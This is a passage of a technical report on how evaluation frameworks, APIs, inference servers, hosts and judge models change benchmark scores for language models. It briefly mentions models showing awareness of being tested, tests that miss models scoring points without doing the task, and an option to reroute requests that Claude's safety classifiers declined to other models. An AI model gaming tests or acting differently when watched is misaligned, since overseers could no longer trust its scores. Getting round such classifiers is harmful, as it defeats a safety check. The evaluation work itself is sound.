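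The choice of API can change what a model can do. Through Chat Completions, GPT-6 Luna can call tools only if its reasoning is off, so a tester who wants an agent to repair software would have to give up either running code or reasoning. Through Responses, the model can use tools and reason. A framework that supports only Chat Completions would probably underestimate GPT-6 Luna as an agent, though it might score the model fairly on questions that need no tools.

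Carrying reasoning forward also matters in long tasks. Suppose a model concludes that a fault must be in one of two files and issues a command to open the first. Inspect runs the command and returns the file's contents. With Responses, it also returns the model's earlier reasoning, in an encrypted form that the tester cannot read, so the model still has its conclusion about the two files. Without that reasoning, the model has its command and the file's contents but may have to narrow down the fault again.

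Other companies' interfaces differ in similar ways. Meta's Muse Spark keeps its reasoning across turns only through the Responses interface, and xAI's Chat Completions interface returns only a summary of Grok's reasoning. Inspect did not preserve the reasoning of either model family through a LiteLLM proxy until October 15, 2026, according to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026). An agent test of Grok through LiteLLM before that date may have given a lower score than a direct test of the same model. The changelog gives no figures for the effect.

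Responses has had its own drawbacks. In *Missing presence and frequency penalty parameters in the playground*, an undated forum thread, a user listed log-probabilities and logit bias among the features the new interface lacked. OpenAI has since added log-probabilities for models with reasoning off.

### Translating reasoning, tool calls and refusals

Some providers return a model's reasoning in a separate field, and some open-weight models write it between tags at the start of the answer. Inspect moves the reasoning into its own block, which keeps a grader from mistaking a multiple-choice option the model rejected for its final answer. On a vLLM server, the tester may have to specify the right parser for the model, or the reasoning can end up in the answer.

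The reasoning blocks share a format, but their contents are not equivalent. An open-weight model may show its full reasoning, recent Claude models provide a summary, and OpenAI's models return encrypted reasoning with an optional summary. If a tester searches these blocks for signs that a model knew it was being tested and finds fewer in one company's summaries, that would not show that the company's models have such thoughts less often.

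For tool calls, Inspect describes each tool once and converts the description to the provider's format. If a provider doesn't support tools, Inspect can imitate that support by putting the description in the prompt and asking the model to write its request between tags. It does this by default for Llama models on Azure. UK AISI warns that the results vary by model and recommends native support where it exists. A low score with imitated tools may mean only that the model is bad at writing the tags.

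Some adapters also give one model help that others may not get. When Gemini produces a malformed tool call, Inspect reports the error and lets it retry up to three times. That seems reasonable for measuring Gemini's best performance, but it makes a test of reliable tool use easier for Gemini. In tests where the model operates a computer, Claude Opus 5.5 gets Anthropic's newest set of tools through Anthropic's own API but an older tool through Amazon's Bedrock, so even two scores for the same model may not match.

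Providers also signal refusals differently. In Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal is a technically successful response with no content and the stop reason "refusal". Meta's interface can signal a blocked prompt in three ways. Inspect converts all of these to one label, "content_filter". But if a Meta model writes its own refusal, such as "I can't help with that", the reply arrives as ordinary text and the scorer has to detect it.

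UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* counts a refusal or an empty reply as zero by default. If a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and answers 72 of the other 80 correctly, it scores 72%, although it was right on 90% of the questions it answered. For a customer who needs those answers, 72% is the more useful figure. Someone testing for dangerous knowledge would need both figures, because a safety filter could be blocking answers the model knows.

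The filters may also differ between the models being compared. Inspect turns off Google's adjustable content filters by default. UK AISI explains that Claude 5 models have classifiers that can decline a request, and that the tester can have up to three other Claude models try it instead. This reduces refusals, but a result labelled Claude Fable 5 might then include answers from the older Claude Opus 4.8. The option is off by default, and the log records when another model is used.

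Inspect treats failures of the test differently from failures of the model. If a model's answer doesn't follow the required format, Inspect marks it wrong. If Inspect can't parse a judge model's verdict, it leaves the question out of the average. By default, an error stops the whole run. This is a sensible choice and would have prevented GPT-5.4's false score on SecEval.

Leaving questions out can still distort a comparison. If the judge often fails to score one model's longest answers, and those answers are to the hardest questions, that model's average will rise. Inspect reports how many questions it scored and how many it left out, so a tester can check whether the numbers differ between models.

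### Reproducing published scores

UK AISI launched Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made tests, in November 2024 with two nonprofits, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* states that the aim was to stop many organisations from privately writing their own versions of the same tests. The collection now has more than 200 tests.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the collection's first eight months, when it had just over 70 tests. Volunteers wrote many of them in groups of five to ten engineers, each of which ran for five weeks under one manager. The volunteers worked in pairs and checked each other's code.

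Before accepting a test, the maintainers ran leading models on it and checked that the results agreed with those of the original version within 5%. Larger differences were "fairly common", and each one required an investigation. They often arose because the test's creators had not published details such as the temperature or the exact endpoint. Abbas and colleagues also found errors in some of the original code, so a copy that matched the published score could still be wrong.

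For these checks, contributors were supposed to run the whole test where they could, but to limit costs they often used a random sample that cost at most $100 or covered 10–20% of the questions. Such a sample can be too small for the 5% rule. A fifth of GPQA Diamond, for example, is about 40 questions. If a model's true score is 75%, even a perfect copy of the test would give a score more than five percentage points off about a third of the time, because of chance variation in the questions drawn and the model's answers. A copy with a small error could also pass fairly easily.

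For agent tests, contributors also read the logs to check that a model or a person could complete the tasks and that broken tools were not causing failures. This is slower than comparing two averages but can find problems that don't show up in an average. The manual checks had to be repeated whenever the code changed, and Abbas and colleagues wanted to automate them.

The collection uses the same prompts for every model, for consistency, so its default scores are better suited to controlled comparisons than to estimating what a model can do at its best.

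### Keeping the tests working

Tests did not always stay reliable after passing the initial check. In a 2025 funding proposal on Manifund, a research fundraising site, the maintainers summarised feedback from six UK AISI staff and two at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. The staff reported that some tests crashed, while others ran to the end with badly configured tools or failed to detect when a model scored points without doing the task. As a result, users were spending their own time checking the tests.

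Updates to outside software also caused problems. Version 4.0.0 of a Hugging Face library stopped some tests from working, and the maintainers warned that an update could also change a test's behaviour without anyone noticing. They expected to have only about two thirds of the engineering time they needed to answer bug reports and proposed changes on schedule. The maintainers had reason to stress these problems because they were asking for money, but their proposal also included praise from UK AISI staff who relied on the collection. Donors provided the $50,000 the maintainers requested.

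Inspect Evals now gives each test a version number that changes when old and new scores may no longer be comparable. Its *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions for agents, as an example. On February 26, 2026, the maintainers raised the benchmark's time limit to six minutes per item, and the version number went from 3 to 4. If a tester had run GPT-4o before the change and GPT-5 after it, part of any improvement might have come from the extra time.

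The tester can then run GPT-4o again on the new version of the test or run GPT-5 on the old one. The second option is safer when GPT-4o is near retirement, although the old version may no longer work with current libraries.

Mismatches can also arise when researchers move their own tests to Inspect. In *ReconBench*, Amanfu (2026) rebuilt a published test in which language models reconstruct the signalling networks of heart cells. The rebuilt test reproduced the original result for recall, the share of true connections that a model finds. The main failure came not from the models' reasoning but from the step that extracted their answers, which was set up for a different format.

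Inspect itself changes quickly. UK AISI released 11 versions between October 6 and October 31, 2026, and several fixed bugs that could have affected scores:

- Two scorers gave full marks to any answer if the reference answer was empty after they had cleaned up its text.
- A blank option in a multiple-choice question could shift the letters of the options after it.
- Some tests that put text before an image had sent them to the model in the opposite order. UK AISI warned that scores on these tests might change.
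- Gemini 2.5 Pro could repeat a tool call after it had already received the result.
- When a run sent requests to several local Hugging Face models at once, Inspect could answer all of them with the first model and its settings.

The last bug is especially serious for comparisons because one model could have answered both models' questions, giving them similar scores. UK AISI does not estimate how many runs it affected. The bug would not have arisen when a tester ran the models one after another.

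A list like this is partly a sign of good maintenance, since OpenAI's 2023 framework may have similar bugs that nobody is looking for. Still, anyone comparing Inspect scores from different months needs to check the changelog first. This is possible because the log records the versions of Inspect and Inspect Evals used in each run.

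## gBench: open-weight models behind an OpenAI-compatible endpoint

Inspect's developers have to update its adapters when providers change their interfaces. gBench, which Google released on November 24, 2026, leaves most of that work to others because it requires the user to supply an OpenAI-compatible endpoint. 杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌开源 AI 评测框架 gBench，开箱即用 86 套评估套件* that Google built it to evaluate Gemma (its family of open-weight models) and other open models. So far it is known to work with the inference servers vLLM and Ollama.

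gBench is a Python package under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It contains 86 test suites for language models and for models that also read images, along with agent tests, a chat-template check and smoke tests at several levels. A smoke test puts a few questions to the model to find out whether the connection works, the template is right and the model can answer at all. The user can then decide whether to run the full suites.

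These checks matter because the user sets up everything behind the endpoint. gBench receives only text, so a fault in the server's settings can look like a weakness of the model. A smoke test will catch a server that returns empty replies, but it will often miss a smaller fault. If a wrong setting lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 80%, the model will still get at least nine questions right in more than a third of ten-question tests.

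Google now publishes gBench as well as some of the models that people will test with it, and Google chose the 86 suites and their prompts. The concerns about OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo therefore apply here too.

### How OpenAI's format became the common one

Many developers wrote their first programs that used a language model for OpenAI's interface. A company that wanted these developers as customers had a good reason to accept the same requests, because they could then switch by changing an address, a key and a model name. The makers of inference servers had the same reason. This short program uses OpenAI's Python library to question a model on the tester's own computer:

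```python
from openai import OpenAI

client = OpenAI(base_url="http://localhost:8000/v1", api_key="unused")
reply = client.chat.completions.create(
    model="my-model",
    messages=[{"role": "user", "content": "What is the capital of Peru?"}],
)
print(reply.choices[0].message.content)
```

Some test software also uses OpenAI's API format. Mastykarz's *Benchmark models using OpenAI-compatible APIs* describes a notebook for testing how well language models handle an app's tasks. The first version worked only with Ollama, and the next worked with any host that accepts OpenAI's format. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, also used the format for *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a tool that checks other companies' copies of its models. The tool can read the user's key from a variable called `OPENAI_API_KEY`, even if it is a Moonshot key and OpenAI has no part in the test.

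A program can therefore use OpenAI's format without depending on OpenAI's service. The program above sends nothing to OpenAI and needs no account there. The planned closure of OpenAI's hosted Evals service did not affect a university's own vLLM server, which could go on accepting the same requests.

This approach still depends on OpenAI's design. The format has fields for what OpenAI's models can do, and other developers have to fit in any other features their models need. Kimi K2.5, for example, can answer with or without reasoning. If a third party serves it with vLLM or SGLang, the user turns reasoning off through an extra field, `chat_template_kwargs`, which passes a value to the chat template. A framework that sends only OpenAI's standard fields can't do this, so the model may reason at length in a test meant to measure its answers without reasoning.

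The format does not limit gBench to open-weight models, so a tester could probably give it the address of a closed model's compatible endpoint. The template check would then have little to examine, and most likelihood tests would be impossible.

### Scoring a locally trained checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Suppose a team has fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and wants to know whether it has improved. The team could start a vLLM server with this command:

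```bash
vllm serve ./my-checkpoint \
    --served-model-name my-model \
    --dtype bfloat16 \
    --max-model-len 32768 \
    --reasoning-parser qwen3 \
    --enable-auto-tool-choice \
    --tool-call-parser hermes
```

If the team loads the original model without the extra weights from fine-tuning, the server still runs normally, and the supposedly improved model scores about the same as the original. The team can catch the mistake by asking both models a question whose answer the fine-tuning should have changed.

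**Applying the chat template.** vLLM normally takes the template from the checkpoint's files. Ollama users can set it in a configuration file called a Modelfile. Without a template, Ollama may pass the question to the model with no markers around it, and the model will often still produce readable text.

Using the right template doesn't guarantee correct output. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer serving Kimi K2 with vLLM and sending it 4,000 requests, many of which called for a tool. Moonshot's own interface had produced 1,286 valid tool calls on this test. The engineer's server produced 218, even though nearly all the requests finished normally.

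Two faults in the prompt caused most of the loss. The first was that the prompt lacked the markers that normally end it and open the assistant's turn. Kimi's template adds them only when the server passes a particular argument, and vLLM, for security reasons, passed only arguments that the template function declared by name. The function did not declare this one, so vLLM dropped it, and the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. The second fault occurred when a conversation contained an empty message. vLLM converted the empty text into a small data structure, which the template printed into the prompt.

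The engineer found the first fault by applying the template separately and sending the finished text to the completions endpoint, which made most of the failures disappear. The same comparison works for any local model. If the two routes give clearly different answers, the server is probably building the prompt incorrectly.

**Setting the context length.** The context length is the maximum number of tokens that the prompt and reply can use together. With the limit of 32,768 in the command above, a prompt of 30,000 tokens leaves 2,768 for the reply, and a reasoning model may use them all before it answers. Ollama sets its own context length if the user doesn't, and may drop part of a prompt that exceeds it, so the model could answer a question about a document without receiving the relevant page.

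Copying an example can cause the same problem. MaxText, a library for training language models, includes a tool that tests checkpoints through vLLM, and its example for Llama 3.1 8B sets a context length of 8,192 tokens. That is enough for a model that answers directly, but it would turn many correct answers into failures for a model that reasons for 20,000 tokens on a hard problem. Each reply includes a "finish reason", so the tester can count how many stopped at the limit.

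The team should normally serve the model at the precision its developer recommends, which for many models is bfloat16 (16 bits per weight). Ollama users often download copies with about four bits per weight. If the original model runs at 16 bits and the fine-tuned model at four, the lower precision may hide an improvement from fine-tuning.

Short tests may not reveal the loss from low precision. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that the company uses AIME 2025, a set of difficult competition mathematics problems, because long answers expose this loss, as well as faults in the KV cache, where the server stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens. The cache has its own precision, which can be lower than that of the weights.

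Moonshot also investigated reports of strange benchmark scores for its reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking, and found that wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of them. Its own interface now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons. A local server will usually accept whatever settings the framework sends, including the temperature of 0 that many testers choose out of habit.

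A missing reasoning parser can leave the reasoning in the answer. The final answer can also end up in the reasoning field. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2*, which classifies failures in NVIDIA's serving software, includes such cases. When this happens, the grader receives an empty answer and gives it zero, even if the model solved the problem.

**Parsing the tool calls.** The tool-call parser converts the model's own notation into OpenAI's format. If it fails, the framework may receive the call as ordinary text, and no tool runs. In the Kimi tests, a call needed an identifier such as "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote "search:2" when similar identifiers appeared earlier in the conversation. vLLM's parser couldn't read the shorter form and discarded the otherwise valid call. Moonshot's interface avoids this by correcting identifiers from earlier in the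 conversation before passing them to the model.

**Running the tests.** The team can now give the framework the server's address. It makes sense to start with the original Qwen3 8B, because its developer has published scores for it. If the team's scores on the same test aren't close to the published ones, the server or the prompt is more likely to be at fault than the weights. The team can then change only the checkpoint and rerun all the tests.

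### The same weights on different hosts

A host has to make the same choices, and its customers usually can't see them. In August 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It ran GPQA Diamond 16 times and AIME 2025 32 times on each host, with the model at high reasoning effort. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists the median AIME scores. Six hosts scored 93.3%, or 28 of the 30 problems. Groq scored 86.7%, Amazon 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure 80.0%. CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of open models, scored 36.7%.

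Lucas Pickup, a Microsoft employee, said that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request for high effort ran at medium. Microsoft updated the software, and by August 20 Azure's median was 93.3%. Groq's had risen to the same level, while Amazon's had slipped to 80.0%, with no explanation so far. ndurner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Amazon also trailed the leading host on GPQA Diamond by 6.3 percentage points.

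A software update removed the whole gap in the median on Azure. But anyone who had used Azure a week earlier to compare gpt-oss-120b with another model would have scored gpt-oss-120b about four problems out of 30 too low, and could not have known this from the replies.

ndurner found differences of sometimes 10 percentage points or more in security tests of the smaller gpt-oss-20b, between a consumer graphics card with Hugging Face's software and a data-centre card with vLLM. Both the hardware and the software changed, so the tests can't say which one was responsible.

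#### Moonshot's check on tool calls

Moonshot's K2 Vendor Verifier tests whether hosts of Kimi K2 handle tools properly, which mathematics problems don't test. It sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own interface. It checks whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's, and whether the calls have the required structure.

The answer to the first question is an F1 score. Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that came on requests where Moonshot's copy also called a tool. Recall is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host's copy matched in this way. The F1 score combines the two:

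$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Even on Moonshot's own interface, results vary between runs because the model samples at random. When Moonshot repeated the test there, the average F1 score for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 was 84%, so Moonshot accepts any host above 80%. The table shows some of the results from November 15, 2025.

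| Server or host | Tool calls | Valid calls | Share valid | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 1,365 | 100% | At least 80% |
| vLLM, open-source version | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76% | At least 80% |
| SGLang, open-source version | 1,269 | 928 | 73% | At least 80% |
| Together AI | 1,266 | 911 | 72% | At least 80% |
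| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84% | 51% |

Groq's calls were all valid, but its copy of the model called tools on different requests than Moonshot's copy did. Nebius made about half as many calls as Moonshot, so its F1 score could not have exceeded 67% even if every call had matched. A fault can also increase the number of calls. On the same test with K2 Thinking, the host Chutes made 3,657 calls, while Moonshot made 1,958.

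Together AI and three other hosts each produced between 72% and 73% valid calls, much like unmodified SGLang and vLLM. This suggests that the hosts were running standard software, and gives no reason to think they had damaged the weights. The vLLM engineer found that many of the remaining invalid calls were for tools the request had not offered, often ones the model had seen earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's interface prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the tokens the model can write.

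So Moonshot's score of 100% is for the weights together with the Enforcer. That is the right measure for a customer who wants a reliable agent, but a researcher comparing Kimi K2 with another open-weight model would need to give both models this kind of help, or neither.

Moonshot competes with these hosts to sell access to Kimi and uses its own service as the standard, so it has an interest in the outcome. It has published its code and half of the test requests, so a host that disagrees with the results can rerun much of the test.

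In 2026, Moonshot released a broader successor, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with its K2.6 model. The company had noticed a large difference between its own interface and a third party's on another benchmark, then tested various hosts and found that such differences were widespread. The new tool first checks that a host enforces the right sampling settings, then runs five benchmarks covering text in images, other visual questions, mathematics, tool calls and software repair. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is manageable for a host but demanding for a customer. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find faults before customers do.

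#### Measurements from 2026

The gaps persist, and on August 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced an index of how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves. The firm runs the official weights on its own hardware as a reference. It gives the reference and every host the same 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (a test of very hard academic questions), and 25 questions about long documents. A host's index is the average of its three scores, each as a percentage of the reference's score.

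For GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the main problem was the limit on output. The most restrictive hosts cut the model off before it had finished reasoning, and it scored half the reference or less on Humanity's Last Exam. On some hosts, gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on the tool-calling tasks, compared with 37% for the reference. On some hosts it also produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same effort setting. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference on most hosts, so large losses are avoidable.

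Because the index is an average, it can be high even when a host does badly on one test. If a host matched the reference on two tests but scored 22% against the reference's 37% on tool calls, its index would be about 86%. But a customer building an agent would care most about tool calls, where the host's score would be about two fifths lower than the reference's.

The next table shows the 2025 medians alongside the index values from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, a page with results from autumn 2026.

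| Host of gpt-oss-120b | AIME 2025, first results | AIME 2025, August 20, 2025 | Index, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Nebius | 93.3% | 93.3% | 102% |
| DeepInfra | 93.3% | 93.3% | 98% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% | 97% |
| Novita | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93% |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
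| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Google Vertex | Not in the results | 83.3% | 78% |

The AIME columns show the share of problems solved. The index gives a host's score as a percentage of the reference's score, so it can exceed 100%. A lead of a few points may be due to chance.

Amazon rose from one of the lowest scores to the highest, while Together AI moved in the opposite direction. Because the tests changed, this does not prove that Together's service got worse. A host with a poor tool-call parser could have done well in 2025, when the test was pure mathematics. A list of good hosts from one year, based on one kind of test, is therefore a poor guide for the next.

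Price is also a poor guide to a host's accuracy. Artificial Analysis says hosts trade accuracy for speed and lower cost, but CoreWeave, the cheapest host of gpt-oss-120b at about 7 cents per task, had an index of 100%. Google Vertex had the lowest index and cost 21 cents per task.

The firm chose questions that separate good hosts from bad ones and gave extra weight to hard questions, so the differences on an ordinary test would probably be smaller. The firm's reference also depends on human choices. For Meta's Muse Spark Open, the firm had to correct SGLang's tool-call parser before using the result as the reference. DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above the reference for V4 Pro.

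Results used to compare models should list the company hosting each model, along with the model's name and the date. A tester who reaches a model through OpenRouter should fix the host in the request, as Moonshot's instructions do, because OpenRouter may otherwise send questions from the same test to different hosts.

### Why a model can answer differently at temperature zero

Willison points out that checking a host would be easy if models always gave the same output. The developer could publish a set of prompts with the expected replies, and anyone could compare a host's replies against them. In practice, replies vary even at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most probable next token.

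Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in the company's research series, *Connectionism*, in September 2025. They asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City", and the replies diverged further after that.

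The variation begins with rounding. A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model adds up thousands of numbers at every step, so a different order can slightly change the probabilities. When two tokens are nearly tied, this may change which one ranks higher.

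Horace He and colleagues showed that the unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish is not the main reason a model's output can vary when the same input is repeated, although this was a common explanation. They multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. The operations that run a language model normally don't depend on which core finishes first.

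The order of addition depends on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. With a large batch, each core can handle one request's sum from beginning to end. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a sum into parts, give each part to a different core and add the partial results. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The variation looks random to a customer, even though the same batch would always get the same replies.

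The remedy is for the software to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, the 80 different replies became one, according to a summary of the study on OpenAI's developer forum. The fixed order is slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the original version added 61.5% to the running time and SGLang's added 34.35%. A ten-hour test would take about 16 hours with the first and 13.5 with the second.

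Testers can now turn on batch invariance themselves with the setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`, described in vLLM's *Batch Invariance*. It works on fairly recent NVIDIA cards and some AMD and Intel cards. For tests that don't go through a server, vLLM's documentation also suggests turning off multiprocessing so that requests are grouped the same way each time. Customers of a closed model have no such control unless the provider offers it.

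The setting is most useful for finding faults. If a team corrects its chat template and 12 answers change, the correction must have caused all 12. The setting is less useful for deciding which of two models is better, because a repeatable score can still be high by chance, and many reasoning models need a temperature well above 0 to work as their developers intended. Results can also still differ between hosts with different GPUs or software versions.

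### Weights that stay and models that disappear

Keeping a model's weights lets a tester rerun it years later, but the weights alone are not enough to reproduce a score. After the vLLM engineer reported the faults in Kimi K2's template, Moonshot corrected the files on Hugging Face. Two testers with the same weights under the same name could therefore get 218 or 1,007 valid tool calls, depending on whether they downloaded the model before or after the correction.

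Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* is a good example of what to save. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it lists the exact revision of the weights, the vLLM version, a fingerprint of the software package that contained vLLM, the type and number of GPUs, the precision, both parsers and the sampling settings. Another tester could use this information to rebuild nearly the same server.

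Hosts of open-weight models change their systems, as providers of closed models do, which is why Artificial Analysis dates every result. A customer who suspects that a host has made a change can check the hosted model against a private copy, but nobody outside the company can do this for a closed model.

Retirement is a bigger problem because it is permanent. If researchers publish a new test of medical reasoning in February 2027, a month after GPT-4o's planned shutdown, they can score Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the same year, but not GPT-4o. A chart of progress on that test would have to leave out GPT-4o, one of the most widely used models of its time, or estimate its score from other tests.

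The best protection is to run the old and new models side by side while both are available. A team that tracks closed models every year could also include the same open-weight model in every round. If that model's score changes while its weights and server stay the same, something in the test has changed.

Even with a model's weights, a research group may not be able to afford the hardware to run it. Artificial Analysis needed four NVIDIA GB200 processors to run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 16 to run Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. A small group would probably have to rent such a model from a host, and would then need to find out how that host runs it.

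## JudgeArena: when the grader is itself a provider's model

Many tests with open-ended answers use a judge model for grading, often a particular closed model chosen when the test was designed. A team that trains a model, runs it on its own server and tests it with open-source software may therefore still need an OpenAI API key to get a score.

The 20 Questions test in the OpenAI Evals registry needs a GPT model for a different reason, because one plays the game master who answers the tested model's questions. *OpenEvals*, a package of ready-made graders, also uses an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, as the judge in its opening example. Braintrust's *Autoevals*, which adapted many of its graders from OpenAI Evals, uses an OpenAI key by default. Both libraries accept other judges, but a tester who copies the OpenEvals example may have a GPT model judging a comparison between GPT and its competitors.

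### Four benchmarks and a choice of judge

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework that lets testers choose the judge as freely as they choose the models being tested. It combines four benchmarks that previously had separate code. In most of them, a judge compares the tested model's answer with a fixed opponent's, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. In MT-Bench's original method, the judge instead grades each answer from 1 to 10.

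| Benchmark | Prompts | Original judge | Usual opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 | gpt-4-1106-preview | gpt-4-1106-preview |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | gpt-4-1106-preview | gpt-4-0314 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | GPT-4.1, or Gemini 2.5 on the official leaderboard | o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| MT-Bench | 80 conversations | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, when comparing pairs |
| m-Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 in each of 23 languages | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 8B |
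| m-Arena-Hard v2.0 | 498 in each of 23 languages | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

In AlpacaEval, the judge model compares its own answers with those of each model being tested. The original method also weights each verdict by the log-probability of a single token, so Claude could not replace the GPT judge unless the method changed.

In JudgeArena, the tester names the judge on the command line. This command, adapted from an example by OpenEuroLLM, the project that hosts the code, compares a local Qwen model with saved GPT-4 answers:

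```bash
python judgearena/generate_and_evaluate.py \
  --judge_model OpenRouter/google/gemma-4-31b-it \
  --model_B VLLM/Qwen/Qwen3.5-9B \
  --model_A gpt4_1106_preview \
  --dataset alpaca-eval
```

The prefix before each model's name determines where the model runs. `VLLM` runs it on the tester's own graphics card, llama.cpp can run it on an ordinary processor or a Mac, and `OpenRouter` sends requests to a hosted model. The tested model and the judge can each use any of these routes. The opponent's answers come with the benchmark, so they remain available after the model that wrote them is withdrawn.

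The judge scores both answers from 0 to 10, and JudgeArena turns the scores into a probability that answer B is better:

$$P(\text{B is better}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.3\,(s_B - s_A)}}$$

Scores of 5 for A and 8 for B give B a probability of 71%, while scores of 8 and 9 give B 57%. JudgeArena uses this method in place of the benchmarks' own grading, so its results are not comparable with their published leaderboards.

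Each run saves the exact command, all settings including defaults, the software versions and the verdict on every pair of answers. It also saves separate hashes (short fingerprints) of the judge's prompt and the question set, so two testers who get different results can check whether either differed. The log also counts answers that hit a length limit.

### Tuning and checking the open judges

The default settings come from an earlier study by JudgeArena developer Salinas and two colleagues. They tested different judge models, prompts, output formats and temperatures, and whether the judge should explain its judgment or see the answers in both orders.

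Lushtaku and colleagues checked the resulting judges against votes from LMArena (now called Arena), a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They used 100 English prompts and the 20 models with the most votes. Cohen's kappa measures how often the judge and the voter agree on individual comparisons, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The Spearman correlation compares the judge's ranking of the models with the voters' ranking. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

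| Judge | Weights | Cohen's kappa | Spearman correlation | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 0.17 (0.14–0.20) | 0.72 (0.36–0.91) | $0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Closed | 0.17 (0.13–0.20) | 0.73 (0.37–0.91) | $0.47 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Open | 0.15 (0.12–0.18) | 0.69 (0.29–0.92) | $4.16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 0.13 (0.10–0.16) | 0.78 (0.47–0.92) | $0.44 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Open | 0.12 (0.09–0.15) | 0.75 (0.41–0.93) | $0.43 |
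| GPT-5.4 nano | Closed | 0.11 (0.08–0.14) | 0.75 (0.39–0.91) | $0.36 |

Gemma matches the better closed judge at about half the price. But both closed judges are small, cheap models, so this does not show that Gemma would match a leading GPT or Claude model. The Spearman intervals are too wide to tell any of the judges apart.

The kappa values look poor, but people also disagree about which of two answers is better. When the researchers judged 200 prompts in French and English themselves, they reached a kappa of 0.2. They also tested judges in other languages. By default, JudgeArena excludes three languages where agreement might have been no better than chance.

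### Simulating LMArena ratings

LMArena turns human votes into ratings, and the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often voters will prefer one to the other. A new model has no votes, so JudgeArena has it answer prompts from past comparisons and has a judge model compare its answers with the existing ones. JudgeArena then calculates the new model's rating from these verdicts and the old human votes.

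To test the idea, Lushtaku and colleagues replaced the human votes for 20 models with Gemma's verdicts. The simulated ratings were off by 54 points on average. A model with a 54-point lead over another should win about 58% of their comparisons, so the method can separate strong models from weak ones but can't rank close rivals.

They then rated eight small open models. Qwen3.5 9B came first with 1103, while two versions of Olmo 3 7B scored 886 and 854. The gap between the Olmo versions is smaller than the average error, which was calculated from a set of much stronger models. Gemma also judged each pair of answers in only one order, although JudgeArena can run both.

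Arena introduced a similar feature, AutoEval, in July 2026 to give models provisional ratings while human votes accumulate.

### How far rankings move when the judge changes

Lushtaku and colleagues ranked their eight models with a single judge, so their results don't show how much the ranking depends on the judge. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured this on 4,000 past comparisons between nine models, all with human votes. Five closed models judged every comparison with the answers in both orders. The table shows how many of the 36 model pairs each judge ranked in the opposite order from the voters. The last column shows how much more a judge favoured its own provider's models than other providers', relative to the voters.

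| Judge | Pairs in the opposite order | Extra support for its own provider |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | +19 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | -14 points |
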